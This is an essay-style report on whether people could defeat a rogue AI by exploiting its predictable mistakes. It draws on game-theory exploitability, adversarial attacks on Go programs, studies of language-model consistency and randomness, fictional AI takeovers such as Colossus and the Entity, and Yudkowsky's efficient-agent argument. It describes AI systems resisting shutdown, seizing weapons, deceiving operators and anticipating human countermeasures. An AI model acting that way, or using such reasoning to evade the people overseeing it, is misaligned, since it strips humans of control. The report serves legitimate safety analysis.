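# Whether humans could defeat a rogue AI by exploiting its mistakes

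## What it would take to win by exploiting a machine's mistakes

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues aims its developers and operators do not want and resists attempts to stop it. Most work in AI safety aims to prevent such a system from arising or to contain one that does. A narrower question is whether people could win by exploiting the machine's mistakes if prevention fails and they have to fight.

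In novels and films, humans often defeat a faster and stronger machine by finding a blind spot or a contradiction in its reasoning in time. But according to an argument from the theory of advanced agents, a sufficiently capable system would make no mistake that humans could predict, so they could not base a plan on one.

Both pictures can be right about different machines. The question is how capable a machine can be, and in what circumstances, before its mistakes stop being useful to its opponents. No rogue AI of the sort the stories describe has fought anybody yet, so the evidence comes from related sources: game-playing programs, experiments with language models (the systems behind chatbots, which produce text and increasingly act through software), products that went wrong in use, and written scenarios of an AI takeover.

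### Errors, predictable errors and decisive errors

The fact that a machine makes errors doesn't mean humans can predict them, and errors that humans can predict wouldn't necessarily decide a conflict. People often overlook these distinctions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy and that advanced language models sometimes get wrong. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies get it wrong. Anyone who has seen the results can predict this error, but it is hard to think of a conflict that counting mugs would decide. A machine is at least as likely to make the opposite kind of error, one that could ruin it but happens without warning and where nobody is looking.

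An exploit is more than an error. It is a way of acting that reliably brings about a system's error and turns it to the opponent's advantage. A simple yardstick for whether defenders have one consists of four conditions:

1. The error exists. There are situations in which the machine acts badly by the standard of its own aims.
2. The defenders can find it.
3. They can bring it about when it matters.
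4. The machine does not correct it first.

An act that horrifies the operators is not an error in this sense if it advances the system's own aims.

The test used here was devised for this report, but its parts have counterparts in research on games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied programs that outplay champions at the board game Go but lose to a trick. They assumed that such programs have weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play in a game that large. Finding them is harder, because a program that learns by playing against itself will tend to have already met the easy exploits and become immune to them. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the victim stays the same while the attacker learns, so the same exploit keeps working.

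All four conditions must hold, so a plan can be likely to succeed at each step and still probably fail. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the plan works about 41% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, it works about 6% of the time. Defenders with many different exploits can improve these odds, as long as a failed attempt doesn't destroy them or reveal to the machine what they are trying to do.

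### Random error and predictable error

Suppose a machine blunders in 1% of its decisions, and each blunder is independent of the rest. The chance that it makes 300 decisions without a blunder is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the chance that it blunders at least once is about 95%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a general form of this calculation for undesired outputs of language models. If request *i* produces the output with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Jones and colleagues were worried that a developer's test of some thousands of requests can show no failures even though the finished product, answering billions a day, will certainly fail somewhere.

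The 95% chance of at least one blunder in 300 decisions is less reassuring than it sounds, because defenders can't tell from it when a blunder will come or what kind it will be. Suppose they can benefit only if they are already in position when the blunder happens, and they can hold that position for 10 of the 300 decisions. Their chance drops to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, a little under 10%, even assuming that they can exploit any kind of blunder.

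Random errors therefore help most when defenders can wait for them. Someone who monitors everything a system does needs only one error, whenever it comes, while a raid that has to succeed on a particular night needs one that will happen that night.

A second machine could have the same 1% average but make all its blunders in one kind of situation. That situation comes up once in a hundred decisions, and the machine always gets it wrong. An ordinary test would give the two machines the same score, but a defender who knows the situation and can produce it can make the second machine blunder at will.

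Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few requests most likely to trigger the behaviour, and that the risk from these requests grows in a regular way as the total number of requests rises. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts could help people fighting a rogue AI if they had a copy of the system to test, but it is far from clear whether they would have one.

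Predictable errors are also harder for a machine to eliminate. It can make every decision three times and go with the majority, but that doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. If the errors are independent and the error rate is 1%, two or more of the three attempts go wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of any blunder in 300 decisions falls from 95% to about 9%.

So which sort do language models make? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure it. They split a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes:

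error = bias² + variance

Variance divided by total error gives a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the model's errors are all consistent, and at 1 they are all inconsistent. The estimates usually came from running each task at least 30 times, using science questions, programming jobs and questions about AI safety. The inconsistent share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain the trend. Model size had a mixed effect. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest.

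If this carries over to a rogue AI in the middle of a long operation, defenders could wait for many of its mistakes but could not choose when they happened. That is far from certain. The models in the study date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts reduced the inconsistency, much as in the voting example, and a system trying to avoid mistakes could do the same. Their measure of "bias" also counts every departure from what people intended, including the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which the machine's opponents would face as competence.

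Consistency is not quite predictability either. A model may repeat an error faithfully for years before anybody notices it.

### Best response and exploitability

Game theory has exact terms for how much a player can gain from an opponent's habits, and rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone.

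Suppose a program throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A player who always throws paper beats rock, loses to scissors and ties with paper, for an average of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points a game. Always throwing rock averages 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and always throwing scissors averages 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. No mixture of the three does better than always throwing paper, so paper is the best response, meaning the strategy that scores highest against this particular program.

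Exploitability is how much more a best response wins against a player than it could win against perfect play. Perfect play would hold the best response to zero, so the program's exploitability is 0.10 points a game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In large games, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, because that would mean going through every possible course of the game. Timbers and colleagues instead train a second program against the first and see how much it learns to win.

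Even in the toy case, the advantage is fragile. Detecting the bias takes many games, because over 100 games it adds fewer than seven rocks to what an unbiased player would throw, while luck alone typically moves the number by about five in either direction. Exploiting it takes many games too, since someone who always throws paper is still behind after 100 games about one time in ten. The gain also lasts only until the program adapts. If it counts its opponent's throws and plays to beat the most common one, it switches to scissors, and each further paper loses a full point, which wipes out the average gain from ten earlier games.

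Programs that adapt in this way have existed since the early 2000s. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) played 43 programs from two old competitions against one another in matches of 1,000 throws. They recorded each program's average result against the whole group and its worst average loss to any one member.

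| Way of playing | Average points per match | Worst average loss to one opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Random | about 0 | about 1 |
| PhasenBott, which switches between set strategies | +232 | 112 |
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | +288 | 4 |

In rock-paper-scissors, random play is safe, but as Timbers and colleagues point out, it only ties on average even against a player who always throws rock, the simplest possible weakness. To do better, a player has to guess the opponent's pattern and act on the guess, which creates a new pattern that the opponent can exploit. A cunning opponent can even fake a habit and punish anyone who falls for it. Human defenders face this risk as much as machines do.

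Greenberg is a hard case for anyone hoping to outwit a machine. It runs many predictors of its opponent at once, exploits nearly every opponent's habits and shows hardly any of its own. The 4 points are only a lower bound on its weakness, because the only attackers were the other programs in the group. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs against each of the 43 individually, they usually found somewhat larger weaknesses than the group had exposed.

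Recent language models are bad at being unpredictable. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six of them play matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick one of two options. One player wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. Foster made matching on one option worth up to four times as much as matching on the other. The matching player should still choose at random with equal odds, since an opponent can easily avoid a player who favors the larger prize. But the models favored it. When the prize was largest, those that reasoned before answering chose that option in 95% to 99.7% of replies, similar to the 96% of people who did so in an earlier experiment. In all 16 replies that Foster read from one model, Gemma 4, the model worked out the correct odds and then picked a single option anyway.

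Foster then offered the models a random-number generator. Some used it nearly every time and some hardly at all when the stakes were lopsided. To measure how much an opponent could gain from the remaining habits, Foster used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best response and tested that response on the other half. Against four of the six models, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than it would have against perfect play. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. The result shows that the weakness is common, but it doesn't show that every leading system has it, because none of the six is its maker's strongest model.

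Training may be one reason a model's moves are predictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) describes rock-paper-scissors matches against an adversary that had access to each model's probabilities for its next move. In some rounds, every model further trained to follow instructions became more predictable than the models without that training ever did.

Foster notes that people who study one copy of a model could use what they learn against other copies, which would help defenders if a rogue AI ran as many instances of itself. But correcting a model's predictable habits takes little effort. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports that a change of prompt was enough to protect a language model from a strong rock-paper-scissors opponent that had been exploiting its habits. A system that could write its own code would hardly need even that. The correction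 can go wrong, however. In a separate task, Foster told six models to choose each of two options with equal probability and showed them their earlier choices. Five of them then switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, which evened out their totals but made them easy to predict again.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

Exploitability is a flawed measure of how dangerous a machine is. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one clever line with a player who always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable because they lose every game to the strategy that works best against them, but the first is clearly the better player. Timbers and colleagues suggest looking at how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts winning.

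The strong chess player does very well against ordinary opponents (its average-case performance) but terribly against opponents chosen to make it fail (its worst-case performance). Wang and colleagues asked whether improving the average also improves the worst case, and found that in Go it need not. They used an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to beat one particular system by making it blunder. The policy was so specialised that amateurs could beat it.

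Tests of language models show a milder version of the same gap. The five best models in the study by Kelly and colleagues answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Even the lower score probably overstates how reliable the models would be in a conflict, because an enemy would not stop at a few variants but would keep searching for one that the model gets wrong.

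Public scores are mostly averages, so defenders can infer little from a machine's reputation about whether an exploit exists, though they can infer more about how often they would find one by accident.

### Levels of capability

The term "superhuman" is too coarse for this subject. Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, provides a finer scale in its entry *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*. The scale rates a machine against humans within one domain, and most of the entry's examples come from chess.

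| Level | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its human operators cannot | Chess programs of 1966 against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | Chess programs of 1986 against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | A home computer of 1991 against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
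| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Gains nothing from human advice | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above human results, or wins in ways that humans do not understand | First signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers since 2007 |

The "efficient" row matters most for whether people can exploit a machine's mistakes. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a system as efficient relative to someone, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that this person can systematically predict in advance. An efficient system may still make errors, but not ones this person can systematically predict and prepare to exploit. The lower levels describe how well a system performs, and a system can perform well and still have an exploitable flaw that nobody has found yet.

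A machine doesn't have to pass through the rows in order. According to Arbital, a machine in a rich domain may be strongly superhuman, with play that shocks human masters, and still have strange weaknesses that sometimes lead it to make moves the masters can see are wrong. Such a machine is not efficient. If the stories are right about any very powerful system, it would be this kind.

Even in chess, it is hard to say when a machine has become efficient. The scale puts the date at around 2016, because teams of a human and a computer had started to lose to computers playing alone, though Arbital asks for a better source. The more cautious entry on efficiency says that chess programs were efficient relative to an ordinary player, but that an expert's claim to have found a better move was still worth considering. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* says that people without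 machine assistance could no longer detect any systematic departure from winning moves in a 2015 engine.

Much of the disagreement is about who counts as "the humans". A grandmaster alone, one with hours to think and one with a second computer are different opponents, and a program may be efficient relative to one but not another. Defenders against a rogue AI would presumably have computers and other AI systems too. The rogue system would have to be more capable to beat them, as long as the defenders' own machines are on their side.

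Every rating also holds only within its domain, and a conflict may not stay inside one. Arbital's *Superintelligent* uses tic-tac-toe as an example. Under the game's rules, a person can learn to play perfectly, and no machine can do better. But in a real game that it badly needed to win, a superintelligent machine might sabotage the other player. An exploit that works within the rules is of little use against an opponent that can act outside them. However, the defenders can also act outside the rules, and a machine that is efficient at one task may be no better than par-human at another.

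## How defenders find the machine's weak point in fiction

Writers have been inventing ways to outwit machines for at least 75 years. Their plans rely on different kinds of mistake, and their heroes learn of the mistakes in different ways. How the heroes learn of a mistake matters more for judging whether such a plan could work outside a story.

### Paradoxes and unanswerable questions

In Gordon R. Dickson's short story "The Monkey Wrench" (1951), Burke McIntyre, a meteorologist at a weather station on Venus, boasts to a visiting lawyer, Cary Harmon, that the station's computer, the Brain, can never break down. It has twenty banks, and if a problem is too big for one of them, it adds idle ones until it has enough capacity. A big enough problem would occupy all twenty and crowd out everything else the machine does, but Burke sees no danger in that, because the banks would keep working until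 they had an answer. Cary bets that he can disable the Brain within a minute. He tells it to reject the statement he is now making, because all the statements he makes are incorrect. Every bank goes to work on the sentence, and the station begins to get cold.

Cary has noticed that Burke's assurance holds only if every problem has an answer. His trick works, but it isn't an exploit in the sense used here, because it hurts Cary himself. People fighting a rogue system that also ran their heating would have the same difficulty.

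The sentence is also not necessarily a paradox. If Cary has ever told the Brain anything correct, his claim that all his statements are incorrect is false. It becomes a paradox only if it is the sole statement that counts, because it then amounts to "this statement is incorrect", which is incorrect if it is correct and correct if it is incorrect.

In the *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd" (1967), more than 200,000 androids hold the crew of the starship Enterprise on their planet and intend to control humanity by serving it. The first officer, Spock, reasons that so many androids must have a central control. Only one android, Norman, doesn't belong to a named series, and Captain Kirk remembers another android calling on Norman to "coordinate" the analysis of an illogical statement. The crew therefore perform bizarre, nonsensical scenes for Norman. Kirk then claims that everything the con man Harry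 Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd says, "I am lying." Norman burns out and the other androids shut down.

The crew do better detective work than Cary, because they have already seen how the androids handle a small contradiction and know where a large one would do the most damage.

In "The General", a 1967 episode of the British series *The Prisoner*, the hero, Number Six, defeats a computer he knows almost nothing about. The General can supposedly answer any question, and Number Two, the official in charge, is about to ask it who has been helping Six. Six says there is one question it can't answer. Number Two accepts the challenge, Six enters "Why?", and the General destroys itself, killing two men, including the accomplice Six was protecting. The General isn't a rogue AI, because it does what its operators want, and Six exploits Number Two's pride at least as much as any flaw in the computer.

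Another *Star Trek* episode of 1967, "The Changeling", comes closer to a real argument. Nomad is a space probe from Earth that has merged with an alien machine for sterilising soil samples. It now destroys whatever it judges imperfect, including the four billion inhabitants of one star system, and it spares the Enterprise only because it has confused Kirk with its creator, Jackson Roykirk. Kirk first tries to reason with it by pointing out that its creator is a biological being, which it considers defective, and Nomad responds by checking his medical files and shutting down the ship's life support. Kirk then gets Nomad to confirm that its order to sterilise imperfection allows no exceptions, and lists its errors: it mistook him for Roykirk, failed to notice, and has not sterilised itself. While Nomad struggles with this, the crew beam it into space, where it explodes.

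Kirk draws a valid conclusion from the machine's own rule, so there is no paradox. Whether Nomad makes a mistake by acting on that conclusion depends on its aim. If the aim is to destroy each imperfect thing on finding it, Nomad is carrying out its instructions. If the aim is a universe with as little imperfection as possible, Nomad ought to destroy itself last, and Kirk's argument should fail.

A paradox probably wouldn't stop a modern computer. The idea has some basis, since early computers had trouble with calculations that have no numerical answer, such as dividing by zero, but modern ones flag the result as invalid and can carry on. No program can work out, for every possible computation, whether it will ever finish, but a machine doesn't need to know that to give up after ten seconds. The Brain is vulnerable because nobody gave it a time limit or reserved a bank for the heating. A present-day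 chatbot given the liar paradox usually explains it and can then answer other questions.

### A failure of recognition

In the animated film *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), a phone-based virtual assistant called PAL takes revenge when its inventor declares it obsolete. It orders household robots to capture every human and launch them into space. The Mitchell family escapes with their strange-looking pug, Monchi.

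*Mitchells vs Machines Dog Breaks Image Recognition*, an entry in a research database of machine vision in fiction, describes how the family uses its dog, Monchi, as a weapon. About 52 minutes into the film, two robots shut down when they try to classify him. About 25 minutes later the daughter, Katie, straps him to the front of the car and drives towards PAL, and every robot that sees him stops because it can't decide whether he is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread. Her father then tries to put her videos of Monchi on every screen, and two defective robots that have befriended the family complete the task.

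The family's plan has the most believable origin of any in these stories. The family sees the error by accident, can easily trigger it again, and faces thousands of robots that make the same error. One of the database's annotators counts the later scenes as hacking because the family by then knows how the robots work.

The exploit doesn't last, because PAL has also made upgraded robots that are immune to it: "We can tell the difference between dog and pig and bread." The dog gets Katie into the building and clears most of the older robots, but the war ends when she drops the phone into a glass of water.

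The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Mitchells vs the Machines, The* (2021) calls the robots' inability to overcome the family "a little implausible" but their confusion over Monchi, the family's pug, "entirely understandable". The robots' shutdown is harder to believe than their confusion, because real recognition systems that fail on odd inputs usually return a wrong label and keep running. A robot that mistakes a pug for a loaf of bread can still arrest the person holding it.

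### Lessons and traps

In *WarGames* (1983), the American military hands control of its nuclear missiles to WOPR, a supercomputer that runs war simulations continuously. A teenage hacker, David Lightman, starts one of these simulations, thinking it is a computer game. WOPR doesn't distinguish the simulation from reality and feeds the commanders false reports of a Soviet attack. David and an AI researcher, Stephen Falken, persuade the officers to wait for actual impacts before retaliating. The bases supposedly under attack report that they are unharmed.

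WOPR then tries to launch the missiles by itself, guessing the launch codes. Nobody can log in to stop it, and disconnecting it would trigger a mechanism that launches everything. Falken earlier compared nuclear war to tic-tac-toe, which neither player can win if both are experienced. He and David have WOPR play tic-tac-toe against itself. It gets draw after draw, runs through all its war plans, finds that nobody wins those either, and gives up control of the missiles.

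This is an odd victory, because the heroes correct the machine's error instead of exploiting it. It works only because WOPR's aim is to win. If its aim had been to destroy the Soviet Union whatever the consequences, it could have learned the same lesson from tic-tac-toe and launched anyway. The officers' check of the machine's output against a source it doesn't control is less dramatic, but it is the part of the plot most likely to be useful in practice.

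In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), the heroes set a trap for a rogue AI called the Entity. The Entity is seizing the world's nuclear arsenals to start a war, and it demands that the agent Ethan Hunt give it access to a digital bunker in South Africa, where it plans to survive. Hunt's colleague Luther Stickell has written malware called the Poison Pill. The team plans to plug the Pill into a module from a sunken Russian submarine, which will fool the Entity into entering a portable drive instead of the bunker's mainframe. Hunt connects the two in mid-air after a fight on a biplane, and his teammate Grace traps the Entity just before the launch.

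The Entity is vulnerable because it has to be in a particular place at a particular time, and its enemies know where and roughly when. This weakness is a need rather than a fault in reasoning, and such constraints could bind even a very capable machine, just as the best chess player in the world will lose from a bad enough position. But the film's plot also depends on the Entity naming its refuge to the man most likely to attack it, keeping no copy anywhere else, and moving in without checking the refuge first.

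The heroes also have to find the wreck, retrieve the module, recover the Pill after an enemy steals it, enter the bunker, defuse a nuclear bomb and act at the right moment. Even if each step had an 80% chance of success, the whole plan would work only about 26% of the time.

### Love and sacrifice

Some fictional machines lose because they do not understand love. In Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965), the computer Alpha 60 rules a city where it has banned love and poetry. The secret agent Lemmy Caution defeats it with a riddle whose answer is poetry.

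In more recent films, love is less certain to work on machines. When PAL asks Katie Mitchell to justify saving humanity, she explains that her family stays connected however hard it struggles. PAL rejects the argument and drops her from its lair. Her father's example has inspired the defective robots to change sides, and they save her. In *The Final Reckoning*, the Entity, which may not understand sacrifice, correctly tells Hunt that Luther will die. Luther later dies when he stays with a time bomb to limit the blast while Hunt escapes.

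A machine can predict what people will do out of love without feeling love itself, which the older idea overlooks. An insurance company can estimate how many parents will run back into a burning house without loving anybody's children. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people doing such things. If anything, love looks more like a weakness of the defenders, since a machine that can predict what a father will do for his daughter can also threaten her. The older idea could still hold for a machine that assumes its opponents will always protect their own lives, but defenders would need some sign that it assumes this, such as a record of its past predictions.

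### Stories in which the trick fails

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, puts a computer in charge of the American nuclear arsenal. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make both governments obey. Its designer, Charles Forbin, and his colleagues try tricks that would work in other stories. They attempt to overload Colossus, much as Cary overloaded the Brain, and it has the programmers responsible executed. They start secretly disabling the missiles during maintenance, but Colossus sets off warheads in their silos and is still in command when the film ends.

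Colossus fails in Jones's sequels, but not through human cleverness alone. By the start of *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), vastly intelligent Martians have immobilised it because they want half of the Earth's oxygen. Losing that much oxygen will kill nearly a quarter of the population.

Defenders can't exploit a machine's error if they assume it hasn't made one. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the astronaut Frank Poole resigns a game of chess when the computer HAL 9000 announces how it will checkmate him. The line HAL gives includes a move that Poole doesn't have to make, but Poole trusts the machine and doesn't check.

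### Whether the mistake fits the machine

Colossus comes closest of the machines in these stories to being efficient relative to the people around it, because it has already allowed for every weakness they think they have found. The table places four of the losing machines on the capability scale, as far as we can judge from the plots.

| Machine | Level at its main task | Mistake that decides the story | Level of that mistake |
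|---|---|---|---|
| The Brain | High-human or better at running a weather station | Spends all its capacity on one sentence | Infrahuman |
| Nomad | Strongly superhuman in weapons, engineering and medicine | Confuses two men with similar names | Infrahuman |
| WOPR | Superhuman at simulating wars | Takes a simulation for a war | Infrahuman |
| The Entity | Strongly superhuman at taking over computer systems | Enters a trap at a place it chose itself | Par-human at best |

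A story can have a mismatch between the second and fourth columns without being absurd, since even a very strong machine can have strange weaknesses. WOPR's weakness is fairly believable, because its job is to simulate wars and nothing in that job would have trained it to check whether a war was real. The Brain is a weather computer that nobody prepared to deal with lawyers. Nomad has been through a collision and a botched merger, which could explain almost any weakness.

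The Entity's mistake is harder to accept because it falls within the domain that makes the Entity dangerous. To seize every nuclear arsenal on Earth, the Entity must have foreseen and defeated the countermeasures of many capable defenders, yet it overlooks Hunt's. A single lapse is possible, but Hunt has to count on it in advance. Real defenders looking for a mistake to exploit would do better to look among the things a machine never had to be good at to become a threat.

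### What stories are evidence of

Unlike real defenders, fictional ones have the advantage of an author who chose the flaw before they started looking for it. Burke explains the Brain's weakness to Cary shortly before Cary uses it, and Luther finishes the Poison Pill before *The Final Reckoning* begins. Suppose real defenders had thought of 50 possible tricks, exactly one of which worked, and had time to try three. If they had no way to tell the tricks apart, their chance of finding the right one would be 6%.

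Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the general case against learning about AI from stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had used the term "generalization from fictional evidence" in a talk as early as 2003, according to the entry of that name on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning. Part of his case is about which stories get told, and here he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that humanity's sudden extinction may be much more probable than human heroes defeating robot warriors, but wouldn't be much fun to watch.

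An observation should raise the odds of a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that 90% of films about rogue machines would end with people exploiting a weakness, whether or not real machines would have one, because audiences want that ending. Then even a thousand such films should not change our estimate of the odds that real machines would have a weakness people could exploit.

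Yudkowsky argued that correcting for happy endings isn't enough, because an author can't write "I don't know". His essay includes a parody in which the only weapon effective against some space monsters has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being a crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black disc from Stonehenge. Real defenders would be similarly unsure which weapon would work, but a novelist has to pick one and describe it.

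A film also leads people to consider a very specific scenario without the evidence to justify singling it out. Yudkowsky measures this evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a hypothesis. If a scenario is so detailed that it needs 100 bits to reach even odds, then 98 bits bring it to odds of 1 to 4, and seven more make it about 97% likely. Almost all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth discussing, and someone who starts by asking whether a paradox would stop a rogue AI has skipped gathering it.

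Knowing about the problem doesn't protect people much. Yudkowsky describes hearing someone cite a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't add much intelligence. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then noticed that they were arguing about a person who didn't exist.

People who scoff at the films can still have the same habits of thought. Carafano (2020), in *AI Robopocalypse*, dismissed stories of AI takeover and then argued that a machine could not fight humanity, because the contingencies it had to consider would grow exponentially until it couldn't keep up. This is how the Brain breaks down, but Carafano presented it as a fact about computers. Human generals and game-playing programs face the same growth in possibilities and manage by ignoring nearly all of them.

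Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight*, agreed that stories provide little evidence but replied that they can alert people to a possibility they had never considered and should not have ignored. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need this, because it would already have every hypothesis in mind, each with a suitable probability. *Learning from Counterfactuals* (2020) describes Dai's idea similarly, as exposure to a hypothesis or a pattern of thought that is new to the reader.

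One commenter on Dai's post objected that in a sane world this would be the job of serious analysis of what could happen, not of what would make an entertaining story. That seems right as an ideal, but it isn't a reason to reject a good idea that came from fiction. Another commenter showed how to separate the idea from the plot. The T-1000, the killer robot in *Terminator 2*, had given this commenter an early notion of a machine that pursues a goal efficiently. The commenter then pointed out that a real one would have killed its target, John Connor, as soon as it had a clear line of sight, or that its masters could have sent a nuclear bomb instead.

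Several of the failures in these stories are worth testing for in real systems. Testers can check whether a contradictory or endless task uses up a system's capacity, whether an input it can't classify makes it stop or guess, whether a group of AI agents depends on a single coordinator, and whether all copies of a model fail on the same picture. The tricks themselves would make poor secret weapons, since anyone designing a machine can watch the same films, and a language model's training data probably includes the plots. *Colossus* also suggests that testers would be safer working on an isolated copy, if they had one. Forbin's colleagues tried their ideas on the machine that controlled the missiles, and it found out what they were doing.

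## The argument that a capable enough agent makes no error humans can predict

In his argument about efficient agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that if a person can predict a machine's mistake, a sufficiently capable machine can predict it too and will avoid it. The argument applies to any trick people could plan, including tricks borrowed from old films, which a language model can anticipate if it has read the plots.

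### Epistemic and instrumental efficiency

On Arbital, Yudkowsky divides efficiency into two kinds, each relative to an observer and confined to a domain.

- **Epistemic efficiency** concerns beliefs. An agent has it relative to you if you can't predict any directional bias in its estimates.
- **Instrumental efficiency** concerns actions. An agent has it relative to you if its strategy always gets at least as much utility, or expected utility, as the best one you can think of within the domain. Utility here measures how well an outcome satisfies the agent's own preferences.

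The argument rules out only errors whose direction humans can predict. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But humans should not expect to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the system could follow the same reasoning and divide its estimate by 1.1.

One way to write this down is to let *q* be the true number, *a* the agent's estimate and *H* everything the observer knows. Epistemic efficiency then requires that

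E[*q* − *a* | *H*] = 0

The left side is the average error the observer should expect, given *H*. The actual error may be enormous, as long as the observer has no reason to expect it in one direction more than the other.

Yudkowsky's main analogy is the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices in heavily traded markets already reflect the available information. Share prices can be badly wrong and sometimes fall sharply, but anyone who claims a repeatable method for predicting 10% moves in the shares of large American companies a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken. Even someone who makes steady money from a simple trick, such as selling options, probably runs a hidden risk of losing it all at once. Defenders whose exploit has worked against an AI five times in a row might likewise suspect a hidden risk of sudden, heavy losses.

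The market analogy applies only to beliefs, because a market sets prices and doesn't choose between plans. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get a reactor design that no engineer could improve.

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument for actions with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only aim is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow strategy X, but we can think of a strategy Y that should yield more paperclips. If the machine is efficient, it won't follow X unless Y has a flaw we missed or X works better than we thought. We still can't be confident that it will follow Y, because there may be a better strategy that no human has thought of.

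Arbital suggests picturing such an agent as a time machine that looks ahead to see how many paperclips would result from each possible output, then produces the output that leads to the most. This is meant to correct people's tendency to imagine the agent as a person they could persuade. Someone who might otherwise try to convince it that humans are worth more as trading partners than as raw material then has to ask whether trade really would lead to more paperclips.

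The time machine metaphor exaggerates what a real agent could do. A time machine could find a 4096-bit encryption key immediately, because it would see which key worked. Yudkowsky intends the metaphor only as a guide to what an efficient agent would choose, not to how powerful the agent would be.

### The argument step by step

These definitions tell us nothing about real machines unless a capable enough agent would in fact be efficient. Yudkowsky's reasoning for this can be put as follows:

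1. Suppose a human can systematically predict that the agent will make a certain error.
2. The human does this by reasoning from some information.
3. The agent has the same information, and any reasoning open to the human is also open to the agent.
4. So the agent can foresee the error.
5. An agent that can foresee its own error corrects it.
6. So the agent doesn't make the error, which contradicts step 1.

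The version of the argument about actions also needs the premise that the agent considers every useful strategy humans can think of and judges it at least as well as they do.

A comment on Arbital gives a shorter proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It assumes that an AI would correct any bias it knew about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own predictions. If humans could predict an error, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected it, so it makes no errors that humans can predict.

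A machine can be better than humans at predicting its errors overall and still miss some that humans foresee. Suppose it has 100 flaws and can foresee 90 of them, while humans can foresee only 10. If the humans' 10 were a random selection, there would be about a two-thirds chance that they included at least one flaw the machine had missed. The real chance is probably lower, since a flaw that is obvious to people is often obvious to a machine as well. Still, the proof works only if the machine can foresee every flaw that humans can, which is nearly the same as its conclusion.

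### What an efficient agent can still get wrong

An efficient agent can be ignorant. *The Power of Intelligence* discusses tasks that even a superintelligence could not do very well, such as predicting chaotic systems, in which uncertainty grows exponentially. If the uncertainty in a weather forecast doubled every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days. An efficient agent might be unable to predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but nobody else could predict it either.

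An efficient agent can also be unlucky. A commenter on Arbital described a trading game against players so much better that any bet would lose money on average, though a particular bet might win. Defenders gambling against an efficient agent could likewise win by luck, but not by foreseeing a mistake.

An instrumentally efficient agent can still lose if it lacks resources. Efficiency means only that the agent does at least as well as any human could think of doing with the strategies available to it. If the agent is confined to one rented server, even its best strategy may fail, and its opponents may be able to unplug it without relying on a mistake.

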